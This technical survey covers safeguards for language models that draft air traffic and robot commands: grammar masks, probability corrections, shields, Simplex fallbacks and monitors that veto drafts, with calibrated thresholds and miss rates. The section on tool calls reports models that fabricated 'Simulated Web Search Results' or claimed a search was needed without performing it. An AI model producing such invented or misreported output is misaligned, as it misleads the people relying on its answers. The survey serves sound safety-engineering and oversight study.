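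They claim only that their own engine's 900 lines of code are easier to test, not that the engine is free of bugs. Every program they replayed was legal, so their test could reveal a token that an engine wrongly masked, but not one that it wrongly permitted. To catch both errors, an operator at runway 22 would also have to replay forbidden clearances, split into tokens in every possible way. Both studies tested engines from early 2025 or before, so they show what kinds of errors to look for rather than how common these are now.

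### Legal instructions that are wrong

Suppose that A1 is now in the air at flight level 150 and should descend to flight level 120. The three rules allow "A1, descend flight level 130", which gives the wrong level, and "B2, descend flight level 120", which addresses the wrong aircraft. They also allow the correct instruction to be issued a minute too late. Additional rules could exclude some of these errors, for example by forbidding levels that another aircraft occupies. But a specification that left exactly one legal instruction in every situation would make the language model unnecessary. As long as several instructions are legal, the model can pick a bad one.

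Some of these errors are much more dangerous than others, even when they change the same number of words. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, developed a score that reflects this. Five air traffic controllers labelled the actions and details in 500 real transmissions, and language models then had to extract the same information. In two of the paper's examples, a model gets one detail wrong, turning "contact Singapore Ground" into "Singapore Tower" in the first and "descend flight level 240" into "descend flight level 250" in the second.

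Each detail i has a weight w(i), based on severity ratings by 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India. Call signs, runways and levels have a weight of 1.0, and the name of the next controller has 0.2. An ordinary weighted average gives the wrong controller 0.92 and the wrong level 0.68. The consequence-aware score uses a geometric average instead:

score = exp( Σ w(i) · ln(ε + m(i)) / Σ w(i) )

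Here m(i) is 1 if the model got detail i right and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.00001. If the wrong details carry a share s of the total weight, the ordinary average is 1 − s, while the new score is about ε^s. A share of 8 per cent gives about 0.4 and 32 per cent gives about 0.02, close to the published scores of 0.39 for the wrong controller and 0.02 for the wrong level. A model therefore cannot make up for a wrong level by getting everything else right.

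The choice of ε determines how harsh the score is, but Chang and colleagues report that other values leave the main rankings unchanged. They also asked controllers to rate how acceptable 200 of the outputs were. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with the consequence-aware score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with a standard measure that treats all details equally.

GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models when the prompt contained only a description of the task. It scored 0.74 on the standard measure but 0.54 on the consequence-aware one, and extracted every action and detail correctly in only 44 per cent of the transmissions. Models often lost the conditions attached to an instruction. "Climb to FL350 after RIVER" (a point on the route) and "climb to FL350" share most of their words, but the shorter version authorises the climb immediately. On average, four models extracted 19 per cent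 of conditions exactly with the basic prompt and 54 per cent when the prompt added rules and examples.

These tests measured how well models understand transmissions, so they do not show how often a model would write such errors itself. But a phraseology mask would permit both versions of the climb instruction and both flight levels. The controllers' ratings could help designers decide which details need their own rules.

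### A legal way to decline

Chang and colleagues recommend combining stronger models with safeguards, including abstention. Under constrained decoding, a model can abstain only if the grammar includes a phrase for doing so. If the approved phrases are all clearances and instructions, the assistant has to issue one of them, even if the model assigned 99 per cent probability to "I cannot tell whether the runway is clear". The grammar therefore needs phrases such as "stand by", to tell the pilot to wait, and "unable", to refuse a request.

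*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) shows that models can fail to call a tool they need when a grammar leaves out that option. The researchers asked models business questions that required a web search or another tool. Without a required output format, all six open-weight models called a tool in every test. When the researchers enforced a JSON format, the same models never called one, although nearly all their outputs were valid JSON. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model, called tools under both conditions. Each model had only five test rounds per condition, but a drop from 100 per cent to zero in every open-weight model is unlikely to be due to chance.

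The researchers traced the cause in one serving program, SGLang. Qwen models begin a tool call with an angle bracket. The JSON grammar did not allow that bracket anywhere a call could begin, so the mask made the call impossible. They did not trace the other model families in the same detail. Telling the models that a tool call was mandatory did not help, and neither did further training on up to 6,000 examples, because the mask acts after the model has computed its scores.

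Some models invented content instead of searching. One returned "Simulated Web Search Results" as a company's background. Others returned empty lists, or set a field to say that a search was needed without performing one. Li and colleagues fixed this by running the model twice, first with tools and no required format, then with the format and no tools. This restored tool use in every test and kept the JSON valid, but required a second model call and a longer prompt.

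At runway 22, the specification should permit "A1, stand by" whatever the state of the runway or the readback record, so that there is always at least one legal transmission. But the mask cannot make the model choose "stand by" when it should, and a model might also use it too often, as the models in the air traffic study did with "Roger." Like "hold position", "stand by" does not help an aircraft that is about to land.

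### How masking distorts the choice between legal instructions

As in the route clearance to Oakland, a mask can steer the model into a legal instruction that it would rarely choose, and this effect can be large. Suppose A1 is in the air, and the model gives "climb" a probability of 0.9 and "hold" 0.1. After "climb", it gives 99 per cent of the probability to levels that the rules forbid and 1 per cent to a legal level. Every continuation after "hold" is legal.

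Both words can lead to a legal instruction, so the mask permits both, and the program chooses "climb" 90 per cent of the time. When it does, the mask forces the instruction to end with the level that had a probability of only 1 per cent.

The correct calculation compares the model's probabilities for whole legal instructions. Without a mask, the model would write a legal climb instruction with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a legal hold instruction with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Given that the instruction is legal, the probability of "climb" is therefore:

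0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.083

So masking produces "climb" 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent under correct conditioning. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can distort a model's probabilities in this way and lead to outputs that are "grammatical but unlikely according to the LLM".

Ctrl-G uses this same weighting by the chance of a legal ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the weighting gives exactly the correct probabilities if those chances are exact.

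The distortion can occur even when the model has no strong preference. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example with strings of five binary digits, where the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. The grammar permits 00000 and every string that begins with 1. All 17 legal strings should be equally likely, but masking produces 00000 half of the time because it is the only legal string that begins with 0.

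The distortion at each step depends on α, the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens before rescaling. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion as log(1/α), which is zero when the mask removes nothing. After "climb" in the example, α is 0.01, so rescaling makes the legal level 100 times as likely as before. The program has to compute α anyway, so it could flag any draft in which α falls this low.

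The guarantee still holds because every output is legal. But A1 may be told to climb to a level that the model gave a very low probability, and the rules don't ensure that this level is sensible. Correct conditioning would avoid that distortion, although the model's own probabilities can also be wrong.

### Correcting the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes complete drafts without a mask and the program discards the illegal ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this can be very inefficient. In the example, each draft has a 0.109 probability of being legal, so the program needs about nine drafts on average. At the median reply times in the air traffic study, nine successive drafts would take 2 to 16 seconds. If only one draft in 10,000 were legal, the method would be too slow to use.

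ASAp, which Park, Wang and colleagues proposed, uses earlier drafts to improve its estimate of how likely each permitted token is to lead to a legal ending. Every estimate starts at 1. If a draft begins with "climb" and 99 per cent of the probability for the next token falls on illegal tokens, ASAp lowers its estimate for "climb" to 0.01. The next draft then has only about an 8 per cent chance of beginning with "climb". In their tests, the model often assigned a higher probability to ASAp's outputs than to those produced by masking.

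ASAp has to discover each illegal continuation separately. When there are many, it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the text, according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024).

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several drafts in parallel and periodically replaces unpromising drafts with copies of better ones. Suppose nine of ten drafts begin with "climb" and one with "hold". At the next step, the program weights each draft by α, which is 0.01 for each "climb" and 1 for "hold". The total weight is 0.09 for "climb" and 1 for "hold". If the program then draws ten new drafts in proportion to these weights, on average about 8 per cent will begin with "climb", which is the correct share.

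*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that this approach allowed small models to outperform models more than eight times larger on tasks such as writing database queries and designing molecules. The paper describes the overhead as small, but the program still has to generate every draft. Princis and colleagues note in *TreeCoder* (2025) that graphics processors can run the drafts in parallel, though this uses more memory. They also compare Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with a complete output and repeatedly rewrites the part after some point. All of these methods approach the correct probabilities if they run long enough.

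Lookahead methods, such as Ctrl-G, estimate the chance of a legal ending before the program chooses a token. SHIM, the system that Özgü and colleagues developed, uses information that the decoding checker already has:

1. The language model writes 1,000 outputs for a grammar without constraints.
2. For each token in these outputs, SHIM records the token and the states of the parser and the scanner. It also records whether the finished output was legal.
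3. A small statistical model learns to predict from this information whether an output will end legally.
4. During generation, SHIM uses these predictions to adjust the probabilities of the permitted tokens, as Ctrl-G does.

As with Ctrl-G, a wrong prediction in SHIM cannot make an illegal output possible. In tests on database queries and formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than those of masking, and about ten times closer than those of ASAp. These averages imply that ASAp, with the number of samples it had, was usually further from the correct probabilities than masking was. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

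SHIM was designed for fixed grammars, but the legal clearances at runway 22 also depend on B2's position, so the small model would need that information too. When an assistant has only a few dozen legal sentences at any moment, the program can more simply have the language model compute the probability of each complete sentence and then choose among them. This gives the correct probabilities without any estimate.

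Developers can also train the language model to work better under a mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this without example answers. It uses an unchanged copy of the model to reward outputs that are likely given the input and that also make the input likely. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points when the program always took the most probable permitted token. On two of the tasks, it matched or outperformed sequential Monte Carlo using ten times as much generation. The method requires extra training but does not slow generation afterwards.

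### The effect of constraints on accuracy

A required format can also make a model's answers worse, an effect Ray calls a constraint tax. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compares small language models prompted for JSON with the same models under a JSON mask. In the main test, three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters attempted short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries.

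| Test | Result (% of outputs) | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Valid format | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Short problems | Correct answer, in any format | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Short problems | Correct and usable | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Short problems | Valid format, wrong content | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Calendar entries | Valid format | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Calendar entries | Correct and usable | 91.5 | 48.0 |

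On the short problems, the mask hardly changed the number of usable answers, but it turned many visible failures into valid records with wrong content. A program can easily detect and discard a malformed clearance, but it needs some other way of checking the level to catch a well-formed clearance with the wrong one.

The calendar result is more surprising, because the format was already perfect without the mask. The duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 wrong entries. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. The schema permitted any whole number from 1 upwards, so the mask allowed 30. Because the errors are concentrated in one field of one model's output, they may reflect a quirk of the model or the decoding engine rather than a general drawback of masking.

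The effect also varied between models. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the mask, because it so often failed to produce valid JSON without it. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, fell from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent correct.

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem first and then enforcing the format. In a smaller test with four models, this gave 40.7 per cent correct answers, compared with 26.8 per cent when the mask applied from the start. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes a similar method and explains that it can work because a free draft makes the tokens required by the format more probable, so the mask has less to override. An air traffic assistant could reason in private text and then write the clearance under the mask, though the extra text would take time.

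In other tests, constraints improved accuracy. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks with four decoding engines. Guidance, the best of the four, raised accuracy from 50.7 to 54.0 per cent on joining the last letters of words, from 52.6 to 55.9 per cent on tracking swapped objects, and from 80.1 to 83.8 per cent on school mathematics. The other engines produced smaller gains or, in one case, no change. The required format put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem. This fits Ray's recommendation, although the model was also larger than any of Ray's.

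Constraints can also save time. When only one continuation is legal, Guidance inserts it without running the language model. On one set of function-calling schemas, this reduced the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

The models in Ray's study and in this accuracy test all date from 2024, and neither study tested clearances. An operator would therefore have to compare the assistant's accuracy with and without the mask on real radio calls, and count valid but wrong instructions separately from malformed ones. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that even a schema's field names can act as instructions. This means that whoever writes the grammar steers the model, so the grammar needs protection against unauthorised changes.

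## Independent monitors that can veto an instruction

A mask that perfectly enforces the three rules at runway 22 still permits "A1, descend flight level 130" when the correct level is 120. An independent monitor offers another chance to stop that instruction, because it checks the model's finished draft before anyone hears it.

### What a monitor can examine

A monitor checks a sentence once, after the model has finished writing it, so it can use slower checks than a decoding checker. A decoding checker has to account for every way the text could continue, at every token and usually within milliseconds. A monitor also works with closed models, because it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

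The monitor can predict the effect of an instruction because it sees the finished text. If the draft tells aircraft A1 to descend to flight level 120, the monitor can add that descent to a traffic forecast and calculate how close A1 will come to aircraft B2 over the next few minutes. A checker that runs during decoding would have to repeat the forecast for every level the model might still write.

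The monitor can also use sensors that the drafting system lacks, such as ground radar in addition to the positions that aircraft broadcast, and it can read them immediately before the instruction is released. A designer could connect the same sensors to the decoding checker, but a sensor error would then affect both the checker and the monitor.

### Alerting, vetoing and correcting

Suppose the assistant drafts a take-off clearance for A1 while B2 is on the runway. A monitor can respond in three ways:

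- Alerting: it warns the controller, and the clearance goes out unless somebody stops it.
- Vetoing: it blocks the clearance, and A1 hears nothing until the system produces something else.
- Correcting: it replaces the clearance with another instruction, such as "A1, hold position".

Alerts, vetoes and corrections all fail in the same way if the monitor misses the danger, but their false alarms have different consequences. A false alert distracts the controller, while a false veto withholds an instruction that a pilot may need. A false correction sends a pilot an instruction that came from neither the controller nor the model.

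Air traffic control already relies on alerts. Luvini and colleagues describe one system that warns controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and another that warns them when an aircraft enters a runway without permission.

### Supervisors that can only forbid

The theory of vetoes goes back to the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system that produces events, such as a machine starting or breaking down, and a supervisor that watches them. The supervisor can disable controllable events but has no influence over uncontrollable ones. It can enforce a set of permitted event sequences only if the set satisfies this condition:

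if s is permitted, u is uncontrollable and u can follow s, then s followed by u is also permitted

The rule "No aircraft holds a take-off clearance while another is on the runway" fails this test because B2 can taxi onto the runway after A1 has its clearance.

When a rule fails the test, there is always a largest set of permitted sequences that passes it, and a supervisor that enforces this set restricts the system as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where one of the cat's doors cannot be closed. The two must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor needs only two states. Once one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor locks the other in its own.

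At runway 22, the least restrictive supervisor withholds A1's clearance whenever B2 could still enter the runway. If the traffic model allows B2 to enter at any time, even against an instruction to hold, the supervisor can never issue a clearance. A usable supervisor therefore needs a model in which B2 obeys instructions, and its guarantee applies only if B2 obeys them in practice.

### Simplex and the simple fallback

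A supervisor of this kind can forbid events but cannot force them. The Simplex architecture adds a fallback. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper as a way to switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not change its items, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correctly sorted even if the fast program is faulty.

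Simplex checks whether a command would leave the physical system in a state that the simple controller can still handle, because a program often cannot determine whether the command is the right one. It rejects any command that might take the system outside that range of states. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on control laws developed for the 747, can manage.

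Another of his examples is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient requests. A language model that drafts medication directions could take the patient's place in this arrangement.

### Shields that correct the output

A shield is a monitor that a program computes from a specification. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, developed shields for hardware that cannot pause, so a shield has to replace a bad output immediately. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Three rules apply:

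- Both roads never have green at once.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both are red.

A device that always showed red in both directions would satisfy these rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, which means the shield changes an output only when it must and as little as possible. After a violation, their shield may deviate from the original controller for at most k steps. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer minimises its changes.

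*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to programs that learn by trial and error. According to the paper, the shield does not depend on how the learning program works, but somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

### A shield for a walking robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, placed a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. The control loop runs 50 times a second:

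1. The sensors produce a 20-bit description of the surroundings, covering the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance.
2. A person or a planning model gives a command in ordinary language, such as "Gallop forward quickly".
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates the command into a 17-bit action. Four bits hold the speed, from 0 to 15, two hold the gait, and others hold the foot contacts, turning direction, crouching and jumping.
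4. The shield passes the action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with one that is.
5. The robot carries out the result.

One rule limits speed to 3 on slippery ground. Another forbids galloping when the slope is above 8, and a third forbids jumping when the battery is below 2.

The shield is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton whose output depends on both its current state and its input. Its state stores the relevant history, so it can enforce rules such as "if slipping persists for several steps, stop". Another language model explains each correction, and the system can pass the explanation back to the planning model.

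### Computing a shield as a game

A shield that checked only the current action could let the robot reach a state with no safe action. To prevent this, the synthesis program treats control as a game between the environment and the shield. In each round, the environment chooses any sensor reading the model allows, and then the shield chooses an action. The environment wins if a rule is ever broken.

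For safety properties, a program can solve the game by elimination. It starts with W(0), the set of all states in which no rule has been broken, and repeats one step:

W(k+1) = states s in W(k) such that, for every reading e, some action a leads from s to a state in W(k)

When a round removes no more states, the remaining set is the winning region. From every state in this region, whatever the environment does next, the shield has a safe action that keeps the system in the region. The shield passes any action that keeps the system in the region and replaces any that would take it out. If the starting state is not in the region, no shield exists for those rules and that environment.

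In an invented example, the robot can reduce its speed by at most 4 levels per step, and the ground can turn slippery at any moment. Moving at speed 8 on dry ground breaks no rule, but if the next reading is "slippery", the robot can slow only to 4, which is above the limit of 3 for slippery ground. The first round therefore removes speed 8 and everything above it. From speed 7 or below, the robot can always slow to 3 in time, so the second round removes nothing. The shield limits the robot to speed 7 on dry ground, although no rule sets that limit.

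A shield computed from a game therefore looks further ahead than SafeDec, which checks only the next action.

### Results in simulation

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four versions of the robot, each in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. The table shows the total number of rule violations in each set of 480,000 steps.

| Source of commands | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
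| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

In longer runs, explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59 per cent but did not eliminate them, so the shield was still necessary.

The zero violation counts are weak evidence about how a real robot would behave. As with Agent-C's perfect scores, the violations counted appear to be breaches of the same rules that the shield enforces. The simulated slope also changes by at most two units per step, which matches an example assumption that Rodríguez and Sánchez give for the environment model.

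The shield also made the robot slower. In a separate test with odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 and violations fell from 123 to 0. The shield intervened at an average rate of about 7 per cent. If that means 7 per cent of the 160,000 steps, it corrected roughly 11,000 actions, far more than the 123 violations it removed. Some of this gap is expected, because a shield must act before a violation becomes unavoidable, but the results don't show how many of the corrections were necessary.

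The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 milliseconds available, which is plausible because it only looks up a transition and evaluates a small function. The reported 3.6 milliseconds for the language model's translation is much harder to believe, since the fastest language model that Luvini and colleagues tested took a median of about 300 milliseconds to interpret one radio call. The system may not have run the model at every step. On a real robot, the translation would probably take far more of the control loop's time than the shield.

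### Whether a shield is safe regardless of the model

Rodríguez and Sánchez claim that the robot obeys its rules whatever the language model commands and however the surroundings change. The part about commands is well founded, because every action passes through the shield and the game allows for every action the language model could propose. The quality of the model therefore doesn't affect whether the robot obeys the rules.

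The shield's guarantee holds only for environments that the model includes. If the shield assumes that the slope changes by at most two units per step, the guarantee no longer applies when the robot reaches the edge of a kerb. The guarantee also concerns only the encoded sensor readings, which classify terrain as flat, rocky, slippery or soft. If the camera system reports wet tiles as flat, the shield permits a gallop. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave sensor noise, rounding errors in measurements and the physics of foot contact to later work on real hardware.

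A translation can also be wrong without breaking a safety rule. If a person says "turn left" and the language model sets the bit for a right turn, the robot turns right. The translator has to turn every command into a valid action, even "Yeah, we are going to a picnic!", and the encoding has no value for "command not understood". The experiments measured violations, interventions and speeds, but not how often the robot did what the person meant.

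The same limits would apply to a shield at runway 22. It could replace every take-off clearance for an occupied runway, no matter which model drafted it, but it would let through a level instruction addressed to B2 instead of A1.

### From radio speech to a verdict

A robot's sensors and actions already come as numbers, but much of the evidence in air traffic control is speech. Luvini and colleagues built a monitor that turns radio calls into events and checks them against the ICAO formulas described earlier. It works in five stages:

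1. A speech recogniser, trained further on air traffic recordings, transcribes each call.
2. A language model converts the text into an event, such as "the controller instructs AZA545 to descend to flight level 120". The system discards any call that fits no event type.
3. Another program reads the positions that aircraft broadcast. It derives each aircraft's level and vertical movement, and uses an airport map to work out which runways are occupied.
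4. The system matches spoken call signs, which are often shortened or misheard, to the aircraft on the surveillance picture. It then sorts all events into one trace by the time they occurred. It also adds derived facts, such as whether a readback matches its instruction and whether a clearance is still in force.
5. A program evaluates the formulas. For each violation, it reports the broken obligation and the observations that prove it.

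During live operation, the program also evaluates the formulas between events, so it can detect that a deadline has passed even if nobody has spoken.

### Results on real and synthetic traffic

To test the whole system, the researchers annotated the busiest hour on each of three days in 2022 at Allegheny County Airport near Pittsburgh, without seeing the monitor's output. They found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks.

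In the table, precision is the share of reported violations that were real, and recall is the share of real violations that the monitor reported. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The counts of detections and false alarms follow from these scores. "Thinking" means the language model wrote out intermediate reasoning before producing the event.

| Language model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Detected, of 12 | False alarms | Median time per call |
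|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 11 | 3 | 1.6 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 7 | 2 | 38 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 | 6 | 0.46 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, thinking | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8 | 6 | 0.3 s |

The headline F1 score of 0.85 is therefore based on 11 detections, one miss and three false alarms. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 65 to 99 per cent. The F1 score is for the model that Luvini and colleagues recommend for analysing recordings. For live use, they recommend the faster Qwen2.5-7B, which missed a third of the violations.

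The formulas were the same in every row, so the differences come from the language model that interprets the speech. To test the formulas separately, the researchers altered 255 real events to create 1,495 situations with known verdicts, for example by removing a readback or making a response half a second late. The monitor gave the right verdict in all 664 legal and 831 illegal cases. The test covered five of the eight rule families and shows only that the monitor evaluates its formulas correctly once it has the right events.

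### Replaying two accidents

The recorded traffic contained no emergencies, so Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the Überlingen and Comair accidents from the official reports and ran the monitor on the reconstructions.

| Accident | Time | What the monitor reported | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | 21:35:01 | One aircraft was still descending five seconds after its collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. | 31 |
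| Überlingen, 2002 | 21:35:03 | The controller repeated the descent instruction while that command was active. | 29 |
| Comair 5191, 2006 | 06:06:00 | The aircraft was on a runway for which it had no authorisation. | 35 |
| Comair 5191, 2006 | 06:06:16 | The aircraft was starting its take-off on the wrong runway. | 19 |

A warning half a minute before a collision could give a controller time to speak to a crew. But the Überlingen warnings depended on cockpit data, and the crew never reported the climb command to the controller. A monitor on the ground would have needed to receive these commands through a live feed or infer them from the aircraft's movements.

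In the Comair case, at 06:05:24 the aircraft crossed the line where it should have stopped, 36 seconds before the monitor reported it on the runway. The reconstructed track was not precise enough to show that crossing. Nineteen seconds is also little time for a controller to notice an alert, understand it and stop an aircraft that is already accelerating.

The researchers had used the same two accidents to work out what the monitor needed to do. The replays therefore show that the formulas can express what went wrong, but do not test how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar accident.

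### What the air traffic monitor would need to veto a draft

Luvini and colleagues' monitor checks exchanges after they are spoken, so it can raise an alarm but cannot stop an instruction. At Überlingen, a veto on the controller's transmissions could have blocked the second descent instruction. But the first was in force before the collision-avoidance system commanded a climb, and only a new instruction could have cancelled it.

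To veto drafts, the system would have to hold each one back and add it to a copy of the trace as if the assistant had just spoken it. If a formula became false, the system would discard the draft. If the formulas were inconclusive, the system would have to release the draft, because every new level instruction leaves a formula inconclusive until the pilot reads it back. The draft is already text, so checking it needs no speech recognition. If the assistant wrote it in a structured format, the system would not need a language model to interpret it either.

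The system would still rely on speech recognition for the pilot's side of the exchange. If it failed to recognise A1's readback, the repeated-instruction rule would block the next level instruction to A1, even though the pilot had answered correctly. If the rule only raised an alert, the same mistake would briefly distract the controller.

The eight rule families also do not cover separation between aircraft. The monitor would pass an instruction to climb to a level that another aircraft occupies, as long as the exchange followed the procedure. Vetoing such an error would require a forecast of the draft instruction's effect, perhaps from the software that already warns controllers of predicted conflicts.

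### Learned monitors with calibrated thresholds

A learned monitor can look for instructions that are legal but make no sense in the circumstances, a case no formula covers. It uses a verifier, a model trained to score how safe or correct an output appears, and blocks the output if the score falls below a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies how to set that threshold.

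Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score s falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, they use conformal risk control, a statistical method that measures the error rate on labelled examples and adds a small correction for chance. Their main experiments limit false alarms. For a veto, missed dangers usually matter more, and the paper covers these too. If the monitor misses m of n unsafe examples at a given threshold, their condition simplifies to:

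(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest share of unsafe outputs that the monitor is allowed to miss. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition, because a higher one would cause more false alarms.

Even if the monitor misses nothing, a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 999. The 12 violations from Allegheny County are enough for a limit of only about 8 per cent. At four violations per hour, collecting 999 would take about 250 hours of busy traffic, and most would be readback problems rather than dangerous clearances.

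The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the researchers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a monitor whose miss rate exceeds ε. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the miss rate below ε for all but a chosen fraction of such sets, but it typically needs more examples.

Neither version rules out any particular failure. Suppose one unsafe draft in 200 clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway. A learned monitor could miss all of those drafts and still have a miss rate of only 0.5 per cent. A logical monitor with the runway rule would block them all if its information about the runway was correct.

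How much the monitor detects depends mainly on the verifier. In *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, the version of the monitor that limits false alarms to 20 per cent caught about 80 per cent of Mistral-7B's wrong mathematics solutions and 99.5 per cent of the harmful outputs in a data set for which the verifier had been specially trained. With a general-purpose verifier, it caught only 32 per cent of harmful conversations in another data set.

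*E-valuator* (2025) presents a more complex method that uses the whole history of scores. It estimates how much more likely that history would be if the output were going to fail than if it were not, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. It caught 54 per cent of the same harmful conversations, on average 55 per cent of the way through, compared with 26 per cent of the way through for the simple threshold. Early detection matters when a user reads the text as it appears, but it saves only a little time when the system holds back a clearance until the end.

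A designer can also limit the error rate among the outputs that the system releases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that releases an output only if its score is above a threshold, and calibrates the threshold to keep the average error among released outputs below a chosen level with high probability. Under the paper's standard bound, certifying an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 18,400 labelled outputs above the threshold, even if none of them contained an error.

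All of these guarantees depend on the live cases resembling the calibration examples. A new version of the language model, a closed runway or a week of storms could change the drafts or the scores, and the operator would then have to label new examples and set the threshold again.

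## Combining constrained decoding with a monitor

A system can use a mask to make unsafe drafts rarer and a monitor to catch most of those that remain. How much this helps depends on whether the mask and monitor fail in the same situations, and on what the system does after the monitor vetoes a draft.

### From draft to transmission

Take again the case in which B2 has stopped on runway 22 but the feed of aircraft positions lists the runway as free. A combined system would handle A1's request for take-off like this:

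1. The decoding checker reads the feed and permits a clearance. The model writes "A1, runway 22, cleared for take-off" and the end-of-text token.
2. The program holds the draft in a buffer, a part of memory from which nothing reaches the radio.
3. The monitor reads the ground radar, which shows B2, and vetoes the draft.
4. The program deletes the draft and turns to a fallback. If the monitor had passed the draft, the program would have transmitted it whole.

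The monitor bases its verdict on radar data that quickly goes out of date, so the verdict should expire after perhaps a second. If the monitor crashes or responds too late, the program should treat that as a veto.

A redraft helps here only if the veto also corrects the checker. Otherwise the checker still lists the runway as free, and the model may write the same clearance again. The program can avoid this by treating the runway as occupied until both sources show it is free.

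Without the buffer, a speech synthesiser could start speaking before the model had finished the instruction. If the monitor cut the transmission after "A1, runway 22, cleared for", the pilot would already have heard most of a take-off clearance and might fill in the rest. Deleting text from a controller's screen would also come too late if the controller had been reading it aloud as it appeared. Releasing one phrase at a time is not much safer, because a condition at the end, such as "after RIVER", can change what the earlier phrases authorise.

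The buffer holds back every word until the model has finished the draft and the monitor has checked it. With the slowest model in the air traffic study, at 1.74 seconds per reply, and another 0.2 seconds for the monitor (an invented figure), A1 waits about 1.9 seconds. If the monitor vetoed two drafts and accepted the third, the wait would be 5.8 seconds, and an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would cover about 400 metres in that time. With the fastest model, at 0.26 seconds per reply, the same three drafts would take about 1.4 seconds. A data link sends each message whole anyway, so buffering there adds only the time the monitor takes.

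### Redrafting until a draft passes

The obvious response to a veto is to ask the model for another draft. But every new draft is also another chance for the monitor to miss something. Let p be the share of drafts that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe drafts that the monitor misses, and f the share of safe drafts that it wrongly vetoes. The monitor passes an unsafe draft with probability pm and a safe one with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). If the program redrafts until something passes, the share of issued instructions that are unsafe is:

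pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose half of the unmasked drafts are unsafe, and a mask lowers this to 5 per cent. The mask blocks breaches of the rules but not other errors, such as a wrong level. The table uses f = 0.02 throughout.

| Situation | p | m | First draft unsafe and passed | First draft vetoed | Unsafe share of issued instructions, with redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 46% | 9.3% |
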